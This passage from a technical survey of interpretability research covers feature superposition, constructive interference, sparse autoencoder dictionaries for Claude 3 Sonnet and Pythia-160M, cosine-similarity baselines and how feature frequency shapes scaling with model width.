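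The pattern also depends on the width of the layer. Prieto and colleagues widened it and measured the total overlap among the months and among the first ten Roman numerals. Both groups were in order in the narrower networks. As the width increased, the month directions became nearly orthogonal, while the numerals still formed an ordered pattern. The months are more frequent, so giving them separate directions reduces the loss more. In this setting, an ordered circle is a sign that the features share a limited space, and it can disappear when the layer is wide enough to separate them.

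The main findings also held with a different dataset and a different type of network. With ten-word chunks from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the directions again formed clusters, and the days of the week formed a circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to identify which of 16,000 words had appeared so far in a text. It developed clusters and a circle of months too.

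### How many words the network can read

Prieto and colleagues tested whether each word in a network of width 800 was in linear or non-linear superposition, using a recovery threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. That makes 4,595 readable words, or about 5.7 per dimension. No such count exists yet for the hidden layers of language models.

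However, we can infer little about constructive interference from the figure of 522. It is smaller than 800, so each of these words could have had its own dimension. They count as superposed even if their directions overlap only slightly with another. The linear group can include both frequent words with nearly orthogonal directions and words that depend on their context.

The two groups leave out 5,405 of the 10,000 words. Presumably neither readout restored these words well enough to meet the threshold, so they are not in superposition at this tolerance. They are probably mostly rare words, and many may resemble the poorly restored words in the cluster plots, which have a meaningful position but no reliable readout. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of words in the two groups, while sparse optimization might recover words that the network's ReLU readout does not.

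### "Beatles": readable only in context

The clearest evidence for constructive interference is that the network reconstructed some words better in real text than on their own. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the R² was near zero when a sample contained one of these words and no others, but above 0.5 on real samples that the network had not seen in training. If interference only did harm, each word would be easiest to reconstruct on its own.

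| Word | On its own | Some of the words that help | Samples with the word in which context improved the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatles | R² near zero | Related words, such as the members' surnames | 81% |
| Christmas | Readout of about 0.2 | "December", "day" | 81% |
| mbar (a unit of air pressure) | Worse than in context | "barometric", "inHg" | 100% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the "Christmas" example, but more of the readout comes from context. Suppose "Beatles" has a squared length of 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. On its own, the word gives a readout of 0. If the surnames in a chunk add 0.7, the readout is 0.7 when "Beatles" is present and 0.2 when it is absent. The network separates the two cases fairly well, but its readout for the word depends partly on the topic.

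Someone who tests a trained network by activating one feature at a time could conclude that it doesn't represent "Beatles", even though it recovers the word fairly well in ordinary text. A probe that finds "Beatles" in ordinary text may largely be detecting the words that usually appear with it. Testing the probe on texts about the band that avoid its name would show how much it depends on those words.

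### Circles and maps that come from a calculation

Some circles are unrelated to co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, such as the word "cat", from value-coding features, which record a number along a direction, such as a city's latitude or the cosine of an angle. Strengthening a presence-coding feature gives more of the same thing, but doubling a latitude gives a different place, and doubling a cosine may give a number that isn't the cosine of any angle.

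They trained two networks on tasks where such numbers are useful. In both, each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and test data, so no two inputs tended to occur together.

The first network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to output the direction from one to the other, as one of eight options such as north-west. It was not given the cities' coordinates, but subtracting coordinates is an easy way to solve the task. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, and plotting these predictions produced a map of the United States.

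The second network added whole numbers from 0 to 112 and started again from 0 after 112, as a clock does after twelve. If each number a corresponds to an angle θ_a, the sum of two numbers corresponds to the sum of their angles, and

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.

The sines and cosines of its inputs are therefore useful to the network. It learned several sine-cosine pairs, and plotting the two values of a pair against each other gives a circle.

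To check that the networks relied on these values, Prieto and colleagues removed either the value-coding directions or everything else.

| Task | Accuracy of the full network | Only value-coding directions kept | Value-coding directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction between cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition with 113 numbers | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

Both networks kept most of their accuracy after losing more than 90 percent of their dimensions, but failed after losing the few that held the values. The map and the circle show how the values are related, and would look the same in a network with no superposition. The map needs only two value-coding features, latitude and longitude, to give a thousand cities their positions.

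### Telling the two apart in language models

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement of features matches how those features co-occur. In their experiments, this test cleanly separates the circle of months from the circle of numbers. The test is harder to apply in language models, partly because co-occurrence can also affect an arrangement indirectly.

Karkada and colleagues removed all information about which months occur together from their Wikipedia statistics and recomputed the word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and months that are close in the calendar occur with similar seasonal words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Checking only whether months occur together could therefore miss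 the cause of the circle.

Word co-occurrence can produce maps in the same way. Karkada and colleagues calculated what word vectors for the 48 contiguous US states would look like if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between states. The main patterns resembled those in actual word vectors and in a large language model. A map inside a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model learned coordinates in order to calculate with them.

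A model can also arrange concepts in a circle without using the circle to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving six steps around it.

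Feucht and colleagues showed this by transferring part of an activation vector between prompts. When they inserted the part that held the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they inserted the result from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model output the sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The addition takes place around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, but at layer 18 they found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which represent the sum as an ordinary number. These are value-coding features, and changing them changed the model's answers.

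This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answers by moving the starting day or month to another point on its circle. The circle can identify the starting month even if the addition happens elsewhere. The weekdays in the same model also look more like presence-coding features than positions on a dial. Gupta and colleagues found that, across tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activation vectors for weekdays fell into seven clusters, with empty stretches of the circle between them.

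### How far the results carry over

The bag-of-words network only has to reconstruct a list of words, while a language model predicts the next token and computes many features that are not single words. The small network shows that co-occurrence and limited space are enough to produce clusters and circles, but it doesn't show how much of the structure in a large model they explain.

The tied weights are a further simplification. Later layers in a language model can cancel some interference by reading a feature with weights that differ from its own direction. Shi and colleagues calculated the possible gain for linear readouts of uncorrelated features, stored along evenly spread directions of length 1. With d features in m dimensions, reading each feature along its own direction gives d/m times the error of the best separate weights, or 12.5 times for 10,000 features in 800 dimensions. Networks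 with separate reading weights may therefore balance filtering and constructive interference differently. Prieto and colleagues leave these networks to future work and have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

The experiment treats each word as a feature, so "Beatles" is a single feature that the network reads with help from other features. One could also say that the network represents a broader feature, "about the Beatles", and only weakly marks which of the words occurred. Shi and colleagues point out that if a method looks for a separate direction for each correlated property, such merging may count as a failure, even where it is the better solution for the network. The researchers could decide in advance what counts as a feature by fixing the list of words, but this isn't possible for a language model.

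## Claude 3 Sonnet and Pythia-160M: what cosine similarity between features shows

Researchers know every feature in the bag-of-words network and can look up its direction, but in a language model they have only estimates, usually the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They compare these latents by the cosine similarity between their directions. A high similarity may mean that two features have related meanings or that they interfere with each other, or it may only reflect how one autoencoder happened to divide up the activation space.

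### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, and Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for it that May. Newer models have since replaced it, but papers on sparse autoencoders still cite these dictionaries as the main example of the method working on a large model. The activation vectors came from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) halfway through the model.

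| Dictionary | Latents | Dead latents | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A dead latent is one that stayed inactive on all 10 million sampled tokens. Each dictionary had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activation vectors, so any map drawn with these latents leaves out up to 35 percent of it.

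The latents are not simply copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge and to Wikipedia's description of it in other languages. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The latent also activated weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations for these weak activations, including interference from overlapping features and the model using smaller values for less central examples.

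### The neighbors of a latent

Templeton and colleagues found a latent's neighbors by calculating the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every other latent's, then looking at the highest values. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's nearest neighbors included latents for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for places in the wider region, such as Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, had lower cosine similarity, and those for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye, had lower similarity still.

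Latents for abstract concepts also had neighborhoods of related latents. Around a latent for inner conflict, one area concerned balancing tradeoffs, and an adjacent area concerned opposing principles and legal conflict. Latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were relatively far from both. A latent for immunology had nearby clusters for weakened immune systems, specific diseases and vaccines. Latents for legal and social immunity formed a separate cluster, so latents that share a word are not always close together.

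Templeton and colleagues concluded that distance between decoder directions corresponds roughly to how related the concepts are. Features that often occur together may produce these neighborhoods, as they did in the bag-of-words network. But the three neighborhoods are selected examples, and a reader who knows the starting concept can easily find a connection to whatever lies nearby.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied many autoencoders, comparing the cosine similarity of decoder directions with the similarity of written descriptions of what the latents respond to. The rank correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures put the pairs in the same order. Latents with closer directions therefore tend to have more similar meanings, but the relationship is loose.

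Similarities inside a language model can miss finer distinctions, such as people's judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether these similarities match human judgments. The cosine similarity between a model's vectors for different words broadly followed human categories but not the rankings within them. When they compared the sets of active latents instead, the correlation with human rankings was close to zero for most categories.

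### What to compare a cosine similarity with

Cosine similarities between features should be compared with those between random directions. For a single pair of random directions in m dimensions, the cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√m, as given in the first section. The baseline for a nearest neighbor is higher, because it is the best match in the whole dictionary. Among n random directions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity slightly below √(2 ln n / m).

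| Width | Dictionary size | Typical size for one random pair | Nearest of all random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.036 | about 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 34 million | 0.016 | about 0.09 |

At a width of 768, chance alone would produce a nearest neighbor with a cosine similarity of about 0.15, even though that is more than four standard deviations from the mean for a single pair. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot calculate its exact baseline. A component shared by all the directions would also raise every cosine similarity, as it does for some models' token vectors.

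The comparison should use the decoder directions v_i, because only they estimate feature directions. An encoder direction u_i is used to read out a feature, and a good readout direction has little overlap with the directions of other features.

For example, the directions for "is in French" and "is a question" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The weights that read each feature without interference from the other are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and their cosine similarity is −0.6. Anyone comparing only the encoder weights would conclude that the two features point away from each other.

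Zhang and Wang give two further reasons. First, a transformer's activation vectors all point partly in the same direction. A latent whose encoder was close to that direction would be active on almost every input, so training for sparsity keeps encoder directions nearly at right angles to it, whatever the latents mean. Second, training discourages near-identical encoders but not near-identical decoders. Two latents with the same encoder are always active together, so the autoencoder can replace them with one latent whose direction is v_i + v_j and reconstruct the same vector with fewer active latents. Two latents with the same decoder direction but different encoders may never be active together, in which case merging them would not reduce the number of active latents.

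### Whether a second training run agrees

A neighborhood may also have arisen by chance in one training run. Training starts from random values, so the natural check is to train again with a different random seed and look for the same latents. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so this check requires first matching latents between the two dictionaries by cosine similarity.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of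 at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 percent of the latents met this criterion. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced agreement between runs, while longer training increased it. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single run misses some meaningful latents. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

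Agreement between runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. They found that autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, like Anthropic's, agreed more between runs. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, compared three runs for each of four types, all with 16,384 latents, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They compared only decoder directions and took the best match for each latent.

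| Type | How it limits activity | Average best match | Latents with a match above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent | 0.71 | 61.1% |
| TopK | The k largest values on each input | 0.55 | 31.2% |
| BatchTopK | The largest values in a batch of inputs | 0.44 | 18.5% |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK here, with nested groups of latents that must each rebuild the vector | 0.43 | 15.8% |

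Even the lowest average is three times the 0.14 expected by chance, so the runs have a lot in common. But for most types, more than half of the latents lack a close match. The runs were short, at 200 million tokens, and used the data in different orders, which probably lowered the agreement.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. On average, a latent had a match of at least 0.7 in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly all runs or almost none. Stable latents, found in at least 95 percent of runs, were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for unstable latents, found in at most 5 percent of runs. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.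 Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents together covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose the latents from one run span a four-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, while those from another use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and two similar mixtures. Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same four dimensions. For a region like this, the cosine similarities between individual latents reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

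The second run must start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had the same random seed, which may explain why other researchers had found good matches between its layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal autoencoders, which were designed to make dictionaries more stable, owed their apparent gains to shared starting values. The paper's own method, which ties the encoder and decoder more closely together, made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B agree better between seeds.

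### How well random directions score

Starting values can have such a strong effect because an autoencoder can do well without moving far from them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of control on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents. The first kept every decoder direction fixed at its random starting value. The second let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder directions instead and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

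| Evaluation | Random controls | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

High scores on these evaluations are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are ones the model itself uses. If two training runs start from the same values and each direction keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value, corresponding directions in the two runs will have a similarity of about 0.64, even if the changes made during training are unrelated. None of the four evaluations tests whether neighboring latents have related meanings, so the controls don't account for the neighborhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet. Repeating the neighborhood analysis on a dictionary with fixed random directions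 would show how much of that structure depends on trained directions.

With artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues could compare the directions an autoencoder learned with the true ones. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, made 20 features active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK explained 67 percent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were far more frequent than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

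### Why the coordinates matter

Even if we know the feature directions exactly, the cosine similarity between them depends on the coordinates used for the layer. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) considers a layer whose output h is multiplied by a weight matrix A. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h with Dh and A with AD⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged, because AD⁻¹Dh = Ah. But each feature direction w_i becomes Dw_i, so the cosine similarities can change.

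Rescaling one coordinate of the activations can change the cosine similarity between features. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Multiplying the second coordinate by 3 turns them into (1, 0) and (0.6, 2.4), which lowers the similarity to 0.24. Dividing it by 3 instead raises the similarity to 0.91. The next layer can reverse either change exactly, so the network computes the same function. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave all cosine similarities unchanged.

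Cain applied such changes to two small image classifiers and compared the activation vectors for different images. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarities changed by an average of 0.13 in the network that classifies handwritten digits and 0.05 in the one that classifies photographs. In both networks, eight or nine of an image's ten nearest neighbors typically stayed the same after the change.

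A trained model has definite coordinates, so its cosine similarities are facts about that model, but they need not reflect anything its computation depends on. One option is to repeat the analysis after whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the activation vectors the same variance in every direction. If two features are close only before whitening, their similarity may come from a few directions in which all activation vectors vary strongly. Whitening is also a choice of coordinates, and Cain doesn't claim that it gives the true angles.

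### From overlap to interference

Even a reliable cosine similarity shows only that two features could interfere. Costa and Tolooshams propose a measure of how much two latents actually interact in the data, called effective interference. With decoder directions of length 1, the effective interference between latents i and j is the product of three numbers:

- the cosine similarity v_i · v_j,
- the share of inputs on which both latents are active, and
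- the average of a_i a_j on those inputs.

The formula comes from expanding the squared length of the rebuilt vector, leaving out the constant b. Costa and Tolooshams call this squared length the reconstruction energy. Its average over all inputs equals the sum of the averages of a_i², plus twice the sum of the effective interference over all pairs. For the French question, the active values are 2 and 1 and the cosine similarity is 0.6. The squared length of (2.6, 0.8) is 7.4, of which 2² + 1² = 5 comes from the two latents separately and 2 × 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 2.4 from their overlap. Interference therefore accounts for about a third of the energy on this input.

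Cosine similarity and effective interference can rank pairs very differently, as these invented numbers show.

| Pair of latents | Cosine similarity | Both active | Average product | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Monday" and the word "Tuesday" | 0.7 | Never | – | 0 |
| "Python code" and "inside a function" | 0.05 | 4% of tokens | 10 | 0.02 |
| "Legal citation" and "year in a citation" | 0.5 | 0.1% of tokens | 40 | 0.02 |

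The "Monday" and "Tuesday" features have the largest overlap but no effective interference, because a token is never both words. The features in the Python pair are almost orthogonal but interact all the time. The citation pair has the same effective interference as the Python pair even though it is rarely active, because its overlap and activations are large.

Effective interference measures how active latents combine in the rebuilt vector, so it leaves out interference that the encoder has already filtered. If "Monday" is active at value 2, a plain dot product with the direction for "Tuesday" gives 1.4, even though "Tuesday" is absent from the input. The effective interference is zero only because the encoder keeps the "Tuesday" latent from activating.

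Zhang and Wang describe a real pair of this kind in a dictionary for Pythia-160M with about 65,000 latents. One latent responds to definite articles and the other to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have one of 0.21. In the sample, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together 7 times. Suppose two other latents had a cosine similarity of 0.1 but were both active at all 366 positions where at least one of the real pair was. If the product of the two activations, averaged over the positions where both latents are active, were the same for each pair, the hypothetical pair's effective interference would be seven times as large.

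The two decoder directions in the real pair, which have high cosine similarity, also have similar effects on the model. Zhang and Wang added each direction separately to the activation vector at positions where both latents were inactive, and the resulting changes in the model's output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The autoencoder seems to have split one direction between two grammatical contexts. Across the dictionaries they examined, 21.5 percent of the pairs with closely aligned decoders were active at largely separate positions.

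### Four ways for an autoencoder to handle interference

The amount of effective interference in a dictionary depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Costa and Tolooshams showed this by training the four types from the table above, in five versions each, on the same 768-wide layer of Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active per token, and trained on 200 million tokens. This gives about 780 active pairs per token out of 134 million possible pairs, so an average pair is active together on only about six tokens in a million. Most overlaps in the dictionary therefore rarely cause interference.

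In the most restricted version, each latent reads the activation vector with its own decoder direction and has no bias, so a_i = v_i · h for an active latent. If the active latents rebuild h as well as they can, the remaining error is orthogonal to all their directions, and

v_i · h = a_i + the sum, over the other active latents j, of (v_i · v_j) a_j.

Both equations can hold only if the sum is zero. When two latents are active, their directions must then be orthogonal. When more are active, positive and negative terms can cancel on one input, but not on every input if the activations vary enough. Training therefore pushes apart the directions of latents that are active together and lets other pairs overlap.

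The measurements fit this account. During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Anyone who tracked only cosine similarities would have concluded that interference was increasing.

The other versions give the autoencoder alternatives to making directions orthogonal.

A bias can subtract the average interference that a latent receives when it is active, as in the earlier "Christmas" example. The bias is the same on every input, so it can't adjust for differences in interference from one input to the next.

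A gain multiplies the readout by a constant. If a latent's own value averages 2 and other latents add 0.5 on average, a gain of 1/(1 + 0.5/2) = 0.8 brings the average readout from 2.5 back to 2. Like the bias, a gain corrects the average but is still wrong on inputs with unusual interference.

A separate encoder can read each latent with weights orthogonal to the other latents' directions, like the weights (1, −0.75) in the French example. The ideal weights depend on which latents are active, so one fixed encoder can only approximate them.

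Costa and Tolooshams predicted each latent's bias and gain from the interference it receives, then compared the predictions with the learned values. The average difference was between 0.03 and 0.06 for TopK and BatchTopK, and between 0.11 and 0.15 for JumpReLU and Matryoshka. With a separate encoder, latents that were often and strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but one latent's encoder hardly responded to the other's decoder direction.

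This freedom also improved the reconstruction. The table gives the share of variance that each version left unexplained on new text.

| Version | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same directions, no bias or gain | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| With a bias | 8.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| With a gain | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| With a bias and a gain | 8.5% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
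| Separate encoder | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a bias, and a separate encoder adds little more. But the separate encoder changes the interference a great deal. With it, positive and negative effective interference together amounted to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction energy in all four types, and a positive 15 to 25 percent remained after they partly cancelled. In the most restricted version, the two largely cancelled.

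Two dictionaries can therefore rebuild the same activation vectors almost equally well and still differ in how much their latents overlap. Because the model and layer are the same, the difference must come from the autoencoder. This makes it risky to compare cosine similarities across dictionaries of different designs, or to treat positive overlap between two latents as proof that the model itself stores the features that way. Most public dictionaries use separate encoders, the design with the most positive overlap.

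Costa and Tolooshams call positive effective interference constructive, meaning only that it makes the reconstructed vector longer. In Prieto and colleagues' work, constructive interference helps recover a known feature. Nobody knows the true features of Pythia-160M, so this effect cannot be tested there. A positive value also does not show whether the overlap reduces the reconstruction error or helps the model.

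Each result comes from a single run, except for the measurements during training, which were averaged over three runs. The totals over training were stable between seeds, even though the individual latents differed. Other researchers' public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, which were trained for longer and with additional techniques, also tended to have positive overlap between latents that are active together. Their effective interference was generally even larger than in the versions with separate encoders that Costa and Tolooshams trained.

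## Token frequency and model width: which rare features a network represents

Each token in a language model's vocabulary has its own direction in the output layer, and researchers can count how often the token occurs. This gives them a known list of features, whereas sparse autoencoders only give estimates. In a large text collection, the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α close to 1 (Zipf's law). The 100,000th most common token is therefore about a thousand times rarer than the 100th.

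*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how uneven feature frequencies affect which features a network represents and how much it gains from extra width. The goal was to explain neural scaling laws, the observation that the loss of language models falls as a power of their size.

### Why frequency matters

Training minimizes the average loss over inputs. If a network drops feature i by always outputting 0 for it, it makes an error only when the feature is active, so the loss rises by p_i times the average square of the feature's active values. Dropping the feature at rank 100 raises the loss a thousand times as much as dropping the one at rank 100,000, even if both have the same average square when active. Frequency thus acts like the importance weights in the 2022 toy model.

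Rare features also get less training. A token's input vector changes only when the token appears in the training text. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that makes up 0.8 percent of the text with one a million times rarer. Under its assumptions, the rare token's vector accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth of the common token's training signal, measured by squared gradients.

At the output layer, every training step lowers the score of each token except the correct one. With plain gradient descent, these reductions shrink as the token's predicted probability falls, and the score stops changing on average when that probability matches the token's true frequency. But most language models are trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each update by the size of recent gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, in which updates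 depend only on the sign of the gradient. In this case, if a model predicts only token frequencies, the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the training batches keeps falling at a constant rate, however improbable the token becomes.

### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues used the 2022 toy model with a few changes. All features had the same importance, active values were spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the probability p_i that a feature was active fell with its rank i. In most experiments, one feature was active on average. The smaller networks had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, and the larger ones had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

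Liu and colleagues varied the degree of superposition by changing the weight decay while keeping the data the same. With ordinary weight decay, the network keeps a vector for a feature only if that lowers the loss enough. Negative weight decay pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, so even the rarest features stay represented. After training, the lengths clustered near 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2.

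In weak superposition, only about m features have directions, mostly the most frequent ones, and they hardly interfere with one another. The loss comes from the features left out. If the network represents the first m features perfectly and outputs 0 for the others, then

loss = 4/3 × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_d),

because the square of an active value averages 4/3. When α is above 1 and d is much larger than m, this sum is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. The trained networks closely matched the formula. It also implies that the loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. When the researchers made the frequencies fall exponentially or along a straight line instead, the loss did not follow a power law.

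In strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from the overlap between them. The loss then falls approximately as 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of frequency distributions. For the larger networks, the fitted exponents were 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. At the same width, the networks with strong superposition also had lower losses.

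### Where the 1/m law comes from

As the first section showed, the squared cosine similarity of two random directions averages 1/m. When d is much larger than m, training cannot lower this average much, because the smallest possible average is also close to 1/m.

If k features are active on average and the square of an active value averages s, the variance of the interference in one readout is therefore about ks/m. Without a bias, the errors in all d readouts would add up to dks/m, which is more than the loss from dropping every feature, ks.

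A negative bias removes most of these errors. To set the readouts of nearly all inactive features to zero, its magnitude must be about √(2 ln(d/k)) times the typical interference. The squared bias is then about 2 ln(d/k) × ks/m. The bias also lowers the readouts of the k active features, which adds about k times the squared bias to the loss. The total loss is therefore proportional to (k²/m) ln(d/k), a result that Guo and colleagues derive more carefully. Doubling the width m halves this loss.

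### When frequencies fall too steeply

The 1/m law fails when a few features are so common that training limits their interference at the expense of the rest. Liu and colleagues describe two groups of features in strong superposition. About m²/2 frequent features have vectors longer than 1, with squared overlaps close to the minimum average. The rarer features have shorter vectors, which training pushes closer together, so they interfere more with one another than with the frequent features.

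In the worst case, the errors on the squeezed features do not shrink as the layer gets wider. Their contribution is then proportional to the total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2, which by the same sum as before is proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)). The measured exponents roughly followed the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). The loss therefore falls as 1/m when α is below about 1.5. For steeper frequency distributions it falls faster, at a rate that depends on the data. With α = 2, for example, doubling the width cuts the loss to about a quarter.

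This rule comes from experiments rather than a proof. If the loss were simply the sum of two such terms, the one that falls more slowly would dominate in wide networks, so the exponent would be the smaller of the two values. Liu and colleagues suggest that training arranges the directions so that the faster-falling term dominates, but they cannot predict exactly where the change occurs.

### Doubling the width: rank 100 and rank 100,000

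Suppose a layer has 128,000 features with α = 1, and on average one is active at a time, with value 1. The feature at rank 100 is then active on about one input in 1,200, and the feature at rank 100,000 on about one in 1.2 million. The table shows what happens when the width doubles from 4,096 to 8,192.

| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Falls by 20%, from 0.28 to 0.22 | Falls by about 50% |
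| Feature at rank 100 | Has its own dimension at both widths | Variance of the interference halves |
| Feature at rank 100,000 | Has no direction at either width | Variance of the interference halves |

In weak superposition, the extra width helps only the features from rank 4,097 to 8,192. The feature at rank 100,000 would get a direction only at a width of about 100,000. In strong superposition, that feature has a direction at every width, and by the m²/2 estimate, it is among the well-separated features once the width reaches about 450.

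But strong superposition doesn't make the two features equally easy to read. At a width of 4,096, the variance of the interference is about 1/4,096 for both, which is 0.3 times the variance of the common feature but 300 times that of the rare one. Doubling the width only halves these ratios, to 0.15 and 150. A linear readout can recover much of the common feature, but recovering the rare one requires a threshold.

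### What decides the regime

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to set the regime. In the networks of Guo and colleagues, which had no such control, the regime depended on width. An earlier section described their result that, when features are equally frequent, a network below a critical width leaves some of them out. The loss from dropping a feature is the same at every width, whereas the loss from representing it falls as 1/m, where m is the width. The two losses are equal at the critical width, which is of the order of k ln(d/k). The width needed for sparse optimization grows at the same rate.

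With unequal frequencies, the critical width is larger, and the rarest features are the last to get directions. Frequent features also occupy a larger share of the dimensions and receive less interference, so the two features in the example would not receive exactly equal interference. Features divided clearly into represented and dropped only for α up to about 1. For steeper frequency distributions, the lengths of their directions varied continuously with rank.

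Weight decay may also disproportionately harm a language model's performance on rare tokens. Pinto and colleagues found this effect in a 2024 study, cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The average training loss doesn't reveal the effect because rare tokens contribute so little to that loss.

### Tests on open language models

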